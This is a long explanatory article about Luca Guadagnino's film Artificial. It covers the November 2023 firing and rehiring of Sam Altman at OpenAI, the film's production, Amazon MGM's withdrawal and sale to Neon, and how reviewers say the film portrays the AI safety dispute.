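# Artificial, Luca Guadagnino's film about Sam Altman and OpenAI

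## The film and the real events of November 2023

*Artificial* is a feature film about Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, and the five days in November 2023 in which OpenAI's board fired and then rehired him. Luca Guadagnino directed it from a script by Simon Rich, and Andrew Garfield plays Altman. Amazon MGM Studios made the film but dropped it in June 2026, and the independent distributor Neon bought it. It premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026 and opens in American cinemas on 25 December, so as of early December only festival and preview audiences have seen it.

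### A nonprofit in charge of a company

Altman, Elon Musk, the scientist Ilya Sutskever, the engineer Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, as a nonprofit in 2015. Its mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people, benefits everyone. In 2019 OpenAI set up a business under the nonprofit to raise money from investors. Microsoft later agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and computing credits, and by October 2023 the business was worth about $80 billion.

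Those investors had bought into the lower company. The nonprofit above it kept control. Its directors could hire and fire the chief executive, and Microsoft had no vote. The directors' duty was to the mission, and OpenAI had warned investors that it had no obligation ever to make a profit. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority of the directors could remove any other director by written consent, without a formal meeting or warning.

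OpenAI's board had six directors in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, Brockman (the chairman) and Sutskever (the chief scientist). The other three were independent and held no shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Three other directors had left earlier that year and had not been replaced. With six directors, four votes were a majority, so Sutskever and the three independent directors together had enough votes to make a decision.

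### The five days

On Friday 17 November, at about noon in California, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas, where he had gone for the Grand Prix, and learned that the board had fired him. Microsoft got one minute's notice. In the statement OpenAI (2023) posted that day, the directors said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay on as an employee. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

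By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return, and the directors were discussing whether to resign and let him back. During those days, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving "directionally good or bad", and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that the exchange inspired countless memes after a jury saw it.

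In sworn testimony in October 2025, Sutskever described two more conversations from that time. In one, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, executives told the board that OpenAI would not survive without Altman and that its destruction would go against the mission. Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. In the other, that same weekend, the directors spoke with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

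On Sunday Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to rehire them both. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch, who became the second interim chief in three days. Microsoft responded by offering Altman and Brockman their own new AI research team, open to any colleagues who wanted to join them.

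That offer gave the staff another place to work. On Monday 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and had not known at first about Microsoft's plan, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He told the lawyers that he had not expected his colleagues "to feel strongly either way". He apologised in public for his part in the firing, and later testified that he had signed the letter to try to save the company.

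The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former executive of the software company Salesforce, joined as chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined as a member. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. OpenAI also gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

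### The charge of dishonesty

The directors' stated reason for firing Altman has held up better than their clumsy handling of it might suggest. In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, they concluded that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons, and that the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman. They criticized the directors for acting hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to reply. They found that the board had the power to fire Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

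Both camps can quote that summary, but the public does not know what the lawyers concluded about any particular accusation. According to *The New Yorker*, OpenAI released no written report of the investigation, though many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the new directors had heard the details in oral briefings, but a person involved disputed that. The committee that hired the lawyers was also part of a board created by the deal for Altman's return, though Sutskever, when asked, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

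In May 2024, Toner said publicly that after years of this sort of behaviour, all four directors had decided that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (Fortune, 2024). Her examples included the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which Altman had not told the board about beforehand, and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund. She also said that Altman lied to other directors to get her off the board after she co-published a paper in October 2023 that put Anthropic's approach to safety in a better light than OpenAI's. Sutskever testified that he thought the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a sitting director and that at one point he too supported asking her to leave, although Toner's complaint was about Altman's alleged lies.

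Sutskever wrote the longest case against Altman, a 52-page memo compiled at the independent directors' request. It opens with the charge that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", undermines his executives and sets them against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo as a disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman knew about the discussions with the directors, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

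The memo looked weaker when OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about it. Most or all of the screenshots had come from Murati. So had the memo's claim that Altman lost an earlier job, as head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, for similar behaviour. Murati was passing on a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't speak to several others named in the memo. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", but no facts that changed his view.

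The case relies heavily on Murati, who testified under oath in the trial of a lawsuit that Musk had brought against OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she worried that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and said that he had at times deceived her. Although she shared the directors' concern about his behaviour, she said that she had wanted him to stay and had pressed them for a fuller justification.

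Other evidence does not depend on her. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was launched without telling it. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had spoken to more than a hundred people with knowledge of him. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the staff memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Some of the evidence is trivial. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Farrow said that colleagues heard Altman claim to have been a champion ping-pong player and then found he was one of the worst in the office. Altman said that the claim was probably a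 joke.

Altman denies the charge. He testified in May 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and attributed the firing to "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, which is close to WilmerHale's wording. He does accept some blame. In an April 2026 blog post, quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he wrote that he was not proud of being "conflict-averse", or of "handling myself badly in a conflict with our previous board". Farrow, who interviewed him many times, found him willing to talk about being a people pleaser and leaned towards the milder reading that Altman tells people what they want to hear. But a board that relies on its chief executive for information has much the same problem whether he misleads it out of calculation or out of a wish to please.

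No court has settled whether Altman was honest with his board. The advisory jury in Musk's case found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted that verdict and dismissed his claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported, so neither judge nor jury had to decide the question.

### Fear about safety

WilmerHale's lawyers found that the decision to fire Altman did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or about the pace of development. Many people had seen the firing as a dispute over AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, intended or not.

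But the people behind the firing talked about AGI a good deal. Murati told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and Sutskever said that Altman was not the man to have "the finger on the button"; Fortune (2025) takes both remarks from Karen Hao's reporting in *The Atlantic*. At the trial, Sutskever called Altman's conduct "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. These remarks are compatible with WilmerHale's finding, because someone could think every current product safe and still not trust Altman with a far more powerful one. On this reading, honesty mattered so much to these directors because they cared about safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #10*, quotes Altman himself as saying that the old board was "genuine in their level of conviction and concern about AGI".

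Some of the documented complaints do concern safety procedure. OpenAI had a Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed new models before release. Sutskever's memo accuses Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought about such a review for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had again relied on Murati, and he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had opposed it. Separately, according to Hao's article, as summarized in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, the directors had already discovered that Altman had not been forthcoming about several matters, including a breach of the safety board's protocols. Toner said that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. All of these complaints are about whether Altman told the truth about the safety checks,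 not about whether a model had turned out to be dangerous.

There is very little evidence for the popular story that a secret breakthrough led to the firing. On 22 November 2023, the day after the deal, news reports tied the firing to an OpenAI project called Q*, which could reportedly do grade-school mathematics, and to warnings about it that had supposedly reached the board. "What did Ilya see?" became a common question in Silicon Valley. Researchers may well have worried about Q*, but WilmerHale's finding on safety and the pace of development counts against it as the cause of the firing. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause", and Farrow and Marantz, who obtained the memos, say they found no smoking gun.

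### A struggle for power

The view that the firing was a contest over who would run OpenAI has more support. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said in the deposition that he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after board members left in 2023. He also had his own grievances. Altman had reportedly reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023, and the memo describes an episode in which Altman told him and a fellow researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

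Ambition explains the independent directors' actions much less well. They owned no shares, none of them took over the company, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats. The best evidence that they wanted power is the talk of merging with Anthropic. Sutskever remembered the other directors, especially Toner, viewing the idea far more favourably than he did. But that talk came after the firing, and he did not know which side had approached the other. If the directors had planned a handover, they would probably have prepared better for the weekend, but WilmerHale found that they had not foreseen any upheaval. Sutskever said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced".

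Power does explain how the five days ended. Nobody had the right to overrule the directors, but the company depended on its staff and on Microsoft's money and computers, and Altman could take the staff with him. Many employees also had a financial stake in his return, because a planned sale of shares at a valuation of $86 billion was in doubt without him. Farrow and Marantz describe Altman telling investors that the board had fired him for no substantial reason, and the board's silence about its reasons made that easy to believe.

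Musk's lawyer pressed Altman in court about his terms for returning, which included removing the old board and having new directors vetted with Nadella's approval. Altman said that the board had invited him and that he returned because he "cared about the mission and the people", California Insider reported. He regained his board seat in March 2024, on the day OpenAI published WilmerHale's findings. Taylor told reporters that day that the directors who fired Altman had acted in good faith, according to the Daily Journal.

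## How the film was made, dropped by Amazon and sold to Neon

Screenwriter Simon Rich was worried about OpenAI's technology before the board fired Altman. Rich is a humorist who has written for *Saturday Night Live*, *The Simpsons* and Pixar, and he created the television comedies *Man Seeking Woman* and *Miracle Workers*. At the premiere of *Artificial*, he said a childhood friend's warning about AI was one reason he wrote the script. Two things he published in 2023, months before the firing, support that account.

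One is the book *I Am Code*, a collection of poems by an OpenAI model that Rich edited with two friends, Brent Katz and Josh Morgenthau. In early 2022, at a wedding where all four were groomsmen, an OpenAI scientist had shown the three friends a raw, early version of the model behind ChatGPT. Hachette Book Group's author page, *code-davinci-002*, credits the model as the author and the three men as editors. Rich's entry there jokingly describes him as a humorist and screenwriter "prior to the invention of AI".

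The other is Rich's essay for *TIME*, *I'm a Screenwriter. These AI Jokes Give Me Nightmares*. He had never written an opinion piece before, he said, but a childhood friend at OpenAI, whom he calls Dan, had shown him things "so messed up that I felt the need to write this article". Rich wrote that most people thought of ChatGPT when they thought of AI, but that far more powerful programs already existed that the public could not use. He was still worried a year later, when a 2024 New York Times profile, *If A.I. Is Coming for Comedy Writers, Simon Rich Is Ready*, reported that he believed AI would be able to outwrite any human within four years.

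Rich already feared the technology itself before the events in OpenAI's boardroom. His fear was not about Sam Altman's honesty or who sat on the company's board.

### The production

Before Amazon MGM took the script, it had gone around Hollywood for months and several major studios had turned it down, according to reporting by Matt Belloni of the news outlet Puck that the film blogger Jordan Ruimy passed on. Ruimy (2025), in *'Artificial'*, names Warner Bros. and Paramount among those studios and says the complaint was a "dull" script.

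In early June 2025 the trade press said that Guadagnino would direct. Fortune (2025), citing The Hollywood Reporter, reported that Amazon MGM was fast-tracking the film but had not formally approved it, and that Garfield was the leading contender to play Altman but had not signed a deal. Guadagnino, the Italian director of *Call Me by Your Name*, was free because another studio had just scrapped his comic-book film *Sgt. Rock*. Amazon MGM had released his tennis drama *Challengers* in 2024 and was about to release his film *After the Hunt*, in which Garfield also appears.

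Guadagnino and Rich produced the film with David Heyman, Jeffrey Clifford and Jennifer Fox, through Heyday Films and JF Films. Most of the cast signed on that summer. Monica Barbaro plays Mira Murati, Yura Borisov plays Ilya Sutskever, Cooper Hoffman plays Greg Brockman and Ike Barinholtz plays Elon Musk. Jason Schwartzman and Mark Rylance are also in it.

Filming began in Dolores Park in San Francisco on 30 July 2025, only about eight weeks after the first reports, then moved to Turin, Italy, and finished in October. Altman and Garfield met by chance during the shoot. Malik Hassan Sayeed, who had also shot *After the Hunt*, was the cinematographer. Damon Albarn of Blur and Gorillaz wrote the score, his first for Guadagnino. The reported budget was $40 million, which is modest for a studio film with this cast.

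### Amazon's deal with OpenAI

On 27 February 2026, while the film was in post-production, Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership. Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion, with the other $35 billion to follow "in the coming months when certain conditions are met" (OpenAI, 2026). The companies also expanded OpenAI's existing $38 billion agreement to rent computing from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, by $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI committed to using about two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's own AI chips and agreed to help build customized models for Amazon's consumer products.

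The conditions on the $35 billion bear on how much of the deal was still unsettled when Amazon gave up the film. According to GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works*, which draws on regulatory filings, Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time. It would have to buy them if OpenAI listed on the stock market or if a milestone that the companies redacted from the public text was met. Its commitment to invest would end if the wider collaboration agreement ended. That agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what would end it.

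Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI in stages, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. It paid $15 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $13.7 billion in the second and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. So Amazon still had at least $21.3 billion to pay when Amazon MGM dropped the film.

### The withdrawal and the sale

In the spring, the trade press expected a 2026 release and a run at the autumn festivals. The first sign of trouble came when Amazon MGM moved the film to early 2027, with a premiere planned for the South by Southwest festival in Texas, though JoBlo's *Netflix and Focus Features pass on Luca Guadagnino's Artificial* notes that many people put the delay down to competition from *The Social Reckoning*, Sony's film about Facebook.

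A few weeks later, on Friday 19 June 2026, Amazon MGM dropped the film altogether. In a statement printed in TheWrap's *Amazon MGM Drops Luca Guadagnino's Nearly Completed Sam Altman Movie*, its spokesperson expressed "the utmost respect and admiration" for Guadagnino and said that *Artificial* "will be better served if it were released by a different studio". The company said it was working with the filmmakers to find one, but did not explain why a different studio would serve the film better.

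By then Amazon MGM had spent around $40 million and tested the film in four markets, according to a New York Times report that GeekWire summarizes. The decision "shocked the filmmakers".

Other companies were already considering the film. They saw it at screenings on the Wednesday and Thursday of that week, and most had turned it down by Sunday. Ruimy (2026), citing Variety, listed Focus Features, Warner Bros.' Clockwork label, A24 and Netflix as having passed. Mubi, a streaming service and distributor of art-house films, was reportedly pursuing it, and Neon was a possible rival.

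*Neon in Talks to Rescue Luca Guadagnino's Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial'* (Loving, 2026) reported on 30 June that Neon was negotiating for the film, and the company bought worldwide rights almost immediately afterward. Neon had already released the best-picture winners *Parasite* and *Anora*, and Borisov received his Oscar nomination for the latter. The People's Movies estimated the price at $20 million and listed Mubi among the companies that eventually passed on the film. If that estimate is right, Amazon MGM recovered about half of what it had spent.

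### Did Amazon drop the film to protect its partner?

Many people in the press immediately thought Amazon had dropped the film to protect its business interests. Cheng and Loving (2026), in *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*, called the decision the starkest example yet of a technology company putting business interests ahead of creative freedom, though they noted that Amazon had given no reason. The Playlist's *'Artificial'* used angrier language, calling the company's statement "polite corporate mush".

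The case rests mostly on timing, which is more suggestive than the headlines made it seem. When Amazon MGM took on the script, OpenAI could hardly have been a close partner of Amazon's. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft the first right to supply its computing and kept OpenAI from developing products jointly with anyone else. The two companies loosened those terms in October 2025, the month Guadagnino finished shooting. Amazon already had some interest in OpenAI when it backed the film, since the two had signed a nondisclosure agreement in May 2023, but it had much less to lose then than it did later.

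The film is also unkind to Altman. The Washington Times (2026) reported that an insider told Variety he and Musk are the characters audiences would "like the least". *Artificial* cost less than a tenth of one percent of Amazon's investment in OpenAI, so an executive could have decided that the film wasn't worth an awkward conversation even without thinking it very dangerous.

Altman's friendship with Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair, explains very little about why Amazon dropped the film. Bezos does not run Amazon day to day, and the reporting names someone else as the person who decided. Altman attended Bezos's wedding in Italy in 2025, and *Explosive OpenAI film features unsympathetic portrayal of Sam Altman* (2026), a Page Six report from early May, pointed to the friendship as a source of awkwardness well before Amazon withdrew.

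That person is Mike Hopkins, the head of Prime Video and Amazon MGM. *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Dropped by Amazon/MGM in Surprise Studio Exit* (Ruimy, 2026) reports that Hopkins watched a completed cut and pulled the film. Belloni's source, someone familiar with Amazon's thinking, said the finished film was much darker than Rich's script or the version Guadagnino had pitched. This is the nearest thing to an explanation from Amazon's side, but the source is anonymous and Amazon has not publicly endorsed the account.

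The explanation that the film was too dark could well be true. A director can film a comic script without changing many lines and still end up with something bleak, and *After the Hunt* had just had derisive reviews, so Hopkins had ordinary reasons to worry about another dark Guadagnino drama. But test audiences had reportedly liked the film, and Attack of the Fanboy points out that Amazon had known the versions of the script since before Guadagnino joined, so an unsympathetic Altman can't have been a surprise. Because the film is about the chief executive of Amazon's partner, "too dark" and "too hard on our partner" overlap as explanations, and Hopkins may not have been able to separate them himself.

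The best evidence that Amazon had a commercial motive for dropping the film is that other studios refused it too. Focus, A24, Netflix and Warner Bros. all turned down a nearly finished film with a famous cast, and none of them was a party to Amazon's deal. The earlier refusals by Warner Bros. and Paramount are even stronger evidence, because they came before the deal existed and before Amazon's exit made the film notorious. People in the business plainly doubted that it would make money.

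But the buyers in June had to cover the purchase price as well as the cost of releasing the film. Amazon MGM had already spent its $40 million, so it needed only to earn back the cost of the release and make more than it could get by selling. The film could therefore be a poor purchase for Netflix and still be worth finishing for Amazon MGM. The buyers may also have had reasons besides money for refusing. The Playlist predicted that *Artificial* might go the way of *The Apprentice*, Ali Abbasi's 2024 film about Donald Trump, which most major studios avoided for political reasons.

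Altman denies any part in Amazon's decision to drop the film. *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon's Decision* (Welch, 2026) quotes him on the day of the premiere as saying, "I never spoke to Jeff Bezos about it." He also says he knows of no one who spoke to Amazon about it, and no evidence has appeared to contradict him. His denial addresses the charge that OpenAI pressured Amazon, but not the more plausible one that Amazon acted unprompted. The Playlist conceded from the start that nothing proved pressure by Altman or OpenAI, and argued that a studio "does not need to be told" to protect a partner worth this much. If Hopkins or a colleague saw a problem coming and acted on it, Altman would never have heard about it.

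The sale to Neon also counts against the idea that Amazon wanted to suppress the film. Amazon could have shelved *Artificial*, but within two weeks it sold the worldwide rights to a distributor known for winning Oscars, which is opening the film earlier than Amazon MGM had planned. The row over the withdrawal gave the film far more publicity than a quiet release in early 2027 would have. Dropping the film kept Amazon's name off it but did nothing to shield Altman from the public.

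Amazon became a major investor in OpenAI, and 16 weeks later its studio gave up a nearly finished, unflattering film about OpenAI's chief executive without giving a reason. It is reasonable to infer that the investment tipped the balance against a film that already looked like a commercial risk. The dates are the only evidence that the studio dropped the film at OpenAI's request.

### Guadagnino's response

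On the Italian talk show *Otto e mezzo*, the host Lilli Gruber asked Guadagnino why anyone saw the film as dangerous. He answered that he couldn't say much while the matter was ongoing, but that "these are industrial policies that are certainly not new". Dark Horizons' *Guadagnino Not Surprised By "Artificial" Dump* reports that he then brought up *The Reagans*, a miniseries about Ronald Reagan and his wife that the American network CBS cancelled in 2003 after conservatives objected. The cable channel Showtime aired it instead.

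He did not accuse Amazon of anything, but the comparison implies criticism. CBS gave way to people who disliked how a drama portrayed a powerful man, and another outlet showed it. The cases differ in that the campaign against *The Reagans* was public, and nobody has found a campaign against *Artificial*. The comparison is also a little hard to square with the report that the decision had shocked the filmmakers, though he may have been shocked at first and later decided that the business has always worked that way.

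In the same interview, Guadagnino played down AI, which frightens his screenwriter. He said that AI itself was not the issue for him, and that from one perspective it was only "a technological gadget", according to The People's Movies' *Guadagnino "Unsurprised" At Amazon Dropping New AI Movie*.

### The route to cinemas

Neon took a while to settle its plans for the film. In June, Ruimy thought the film might go to Venice, where Guadagnino had premiered five of his last seven films. In July, mxdwn's *Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Biopic 'Artificial' Bypasses Fall Festival Circuit* (2026) reported that it would skip the big autumn festivals.

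That report turned out to be wrong. The New York Film Festival added *Artificial* to its Main Slate, the festival's central programme, with a world premiere on 5 October at Alice Tully Hall. Guadagnino and members of the cast were due to attend, according to the press release in Awards Radar's *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Will Have Its World Premiere* (2026). The London Film Festival followed with a gala screening on 11 October, Screen Daily reported. Neon set the American release for 25 December, within the awards season that the film would have missed under Amazon MGM's delay.

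## How the film presents the dispute over AI safety

*Artificial* covers two decades, according to people who have seen it. Much of the press instead calls it a story of five days, including Young (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s OpenAI Movie Artificial Gets First Teaser Trailer*, and Stern (2026), in *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield's 'Artificial' Imitation*. The film opens in Toronto in 2003, when Ilya Sutskever is 17, and works forward to Altman's firing in November 2023, which gets less time than some viewers hoped. Wales (2026), in *Artificial LFF review*, wanted more of the firing but conceded that the film was already long enough. Most of its two hours and 20 minutes are about how Sutskever came to trust Altman.

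### Sutskever at the centre

Altman is the starring role, but the film is told mainly from Sutskever's point of view. Ruimy (2025), in *‘Artificial’: Luca Guadagnino’s OpenAI Movie Struggled to Find a Studio*, says Matt Belloni of Puck reported in July 2025 that the script centred on Sutskever. By May 2026, Ruimy (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Delayed to 2027*, was describing the character as an idealistic, slightly naive figure who carries the first half. Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, calls him the hero, fighting almost alone to stop something he helped to start.

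The supporting cast includes Barbaro as Murati, Hoffman as Brockman and Barinholtz as a broadly comic Musk. Mark Rylance plays Geoffrey Hinton, the University of Toronto scientist who taught Sutskever and later won a Nobel Prize. Chris O'Dowd plays a Google executive named John, and Will Angus plays Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic.

Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, three of OpenAI's six directors in November 2023, are major characters. The cast list in Karlston (2026), *'Artificial' Trailer*, does not credit anyone as the other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. It gives no role for Jason Schwartzman or Billie Lourd, however, so some of them may be among the unannounced parts. Cheshire (2026), in *NYFF 2026*, describes a climactic showdown between Altman, Sutskever and the directors, so the board appears in some form. The three independent directors cast three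 of the four votes against Altman, and Toner has made the fullest public case for the firing. If the film leaves them in the background, it makes the decision look much more like Sutskever's personal revolt than it was.

### Hinton's laboratory and Google

Yorke (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, describes an opening scene in which Sutskever barges into Hinton's classroom to ask for a job in his research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules. Hinton dismisses him, but Sutskever returns moments later and marks the oversights in Hinton's work on the board. Adams (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI*, places the scene in an office and says Sutskever erases Hinton's calculations to make room for his own.

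The real meeting was quieter than the film's version. Hinton has said that Sutskever knocked on his office door and explained that he had spent the summer frying chips and would rather work in the lab. Hinton gave him a paper to read, and about a week later Sutskever came back with an objection that experts had taken years to reach. The film shortens the week to about a minute and makes Sutskever ruder. It does get the date right: the New York Film Festival's synopsis, printed in VIMooZ's *New York Film Festival Adds World Premieres of Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’* (2026), has Sutskever starting work under Hinton in 2003, although One Mann's Movies' review of *Artificial* (2026) puts the opening in 2012.

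In the next big event, set in 2012, Hinton and Sutskever auction their start-up and Google wins. Yorke gives the price as $20 million, while ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) gives it as $44 million, which is what Google paid in real life. Both reviewers mention two sellers, but the real company had a third founder, Alex Krizhevsky, who had built the image-recognition program that made it worth buying.

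The argument about safety begins at Google, in a November 2014 meeting chaired by O'Dowd's executive. Sutskever says that AGI could arrive within 30 or 40 years. Hinton calls the idea "dangerous nonsense" and puts AGI at least a century away, according to One Mann's Movies. Hinton also keeps his student's ambition in check because he thinks people must establish that such powerful systems are safe before building them, according to The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins*.

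These two positions are in some tension, since someone who expects AGI in a hundred years has little reason to insist on safety checks for it now. The real Hinton was relaxed about AGI for most of his career and began warning about it late. When he left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the dangers, he said he had once thought AGI was 30 to 50 years off, or even longer, but no longer did. So the forecast Sutskever is scolded for in the film is close to what Hinton himself believed, and the film's Hinton shows some of the real Hinton's 2023 caution about nine years early.

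The film is also unfair to Google. Yorke describes O'Dowd's character as a top executive who can't see how the company could make money from AI. By November 2014, the real Google was using neural networks for speech recognition, and it had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory whose declared aim was AGI, that January. The story needs a reason for Sutskever to leave, and a boss who doesn't see AI's commercial value is easy to dramatize.

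### The recruitment

When Altman and Musk find Sutskever, he feels that nobody around him shares his vision. He wants to build AGI sooner than Google will let him. Altman, whom The A.V. Club describes as a hype man, wants an opportunity that no one else has noticed. He does most of the persuading, while Musk is sceptical. Cheshire summarises the offer as a venture that will bring immense benefits to humanity and make its leaders rich. Guadagnino films Sutskever's acceptance as a seduction, with a close-up of Altman's hand as he embraces Sutskever.

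OpenAI did make the promise to humanity. Its founding statement, from December 2015, said that its goal was to benefit "humanity as a whole" without any need to make a financial return. Yorke says Sutskever left Google before the end of that year, which is consistent with that date. Cheshire dates the founding to 2016, but that is when the staff started work in Brockman's apartment, which also appears in the film.

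If the film has Altman tempting Sutskever with money as well as ideals, it combines OpenAI's founding with a later period, when the company could promise riches. In 2015, OpenAI was a nonprofit with no shares to give out, and Sutskever turned down a larger offer from Google to join it.

Reviewers say less about fear, which was a large part of the real pitch to Sutskever. Musk and Altman worried that Google would reach AGI first and control it alone. In February 2015, months before he recruited Sutskever, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Sincerely or not, he was offering Sutskever a safer way to build something both men said was dangerous. A story in which an idealist falls for a salesman leaves out the odd fact that OpenAI's founders gave the danger of AGI as a reason to build it.

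Sutskever was also less innocent than the film portrays him. According to One Mann's Movies, the new company in the film presents itself as a maker of "safe, open source AI". In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later published, the real Sutskever told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment.

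### Growth

After OpenAI is founded, the film becomes something like a college comedy. The young staff celebrate a breakthrough with beer, shown in slow motion. Musk drops in to check on progress and snaps that he is no good at waiting. Work and life merge, and Altman gradually turns the staff into what Adams calls "a cult of exactly one", leading them in chants of "Feel the AGI!" around campfires.

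The chant is real, but Sutskever led it. Karen Hao's reporting in *The Atlantic* describes him starting it at the company's 2022 holiday party, and burning a wooden effigy at a staff retreat to represent an AI that had turned against human interests. By Adams's account, the film gives Altman the most cultish behavior the real Sutskever is known for. The change is revealing because the real Sutskever believed zealously in AGI and was also badly frightened of it, and the two feelings seem to have fed each other. With the zeal moved to Altman, the film's Sutskever can grow frightened without viewers wondering how much he did to whip up the enthusiasm.

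In this part of the film, Altman wants OpenAI to grow. The A.V. Club says he pushes a company built on ethical ideals to sacrifice them for growth, and Wales says he puts profit ahead of ethics and safety. This brings him into conflict with Sutskever and Murati. In reality, it was more of a joint decision. By 2017 Sutskever, Brockman and Musk had all discussed turning OpenAI into a business or attaching one to it, because the research needed far more computing power than donors would pay for. Musk left the board in early 2018 after failing to get control of the company, and Altman's arrangement with investors followed a year later. Altman did lead the commercial push, but he didn't have to persuade Sutskever that OpenAI needed investors.

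Adams also writes that the film's Sutskever is "the absolute last person to notice" what sort of people he has joined. The real Sutskever had doubts by September 2017, when he sent Musk and Altman an email, on behalf of himself and Brockman, that questioned whether AGI was really Altman's main motivation and why Altman cared so much about being chief executive. He later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before he acted. A slow awakening makes a better plot than six years of intermittent doubt, but it omits the fact that Sutskever stayed in spite of his suspicions.

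The supporting characters lose more detail. Yorke sees Murati as a sceptical voice of conscience, but Wales came away with no idea what she or Brockman did at OpenAI. The real Murati was more interesting than a voice of conscience, because she supplied most of the evidence against Altman, took his job and then tried to bring him back. In the film, as in life, Amodei arrives from Google within months of OpenAI's founding. His departure at the end of 2020, with several colleagues who distrusted the company's approach to safety, was its biggest split over the issue before Altman was fired.

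### The showdown

By 2023 Sutskever is afraid of the technology he has worked on since he was a teenager. Gohil (2026), in *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)*, describes him as torn between that fear and his loyalty to his colleagues, especially Altman, and thinks the friendship makes the conflict more interesting than a corporate dispute. Sutskever's colleagues accuse Altman of lying, manipulating people and stirring up division to stay in charge, and Sutskever wants to stop him. According to Wales, the board shares Sutskever's ethical worries about the product, but Altman doesn't. In Cheshire's telling, Altman regains his company through a fast campaign that relies more and more on his personal power.

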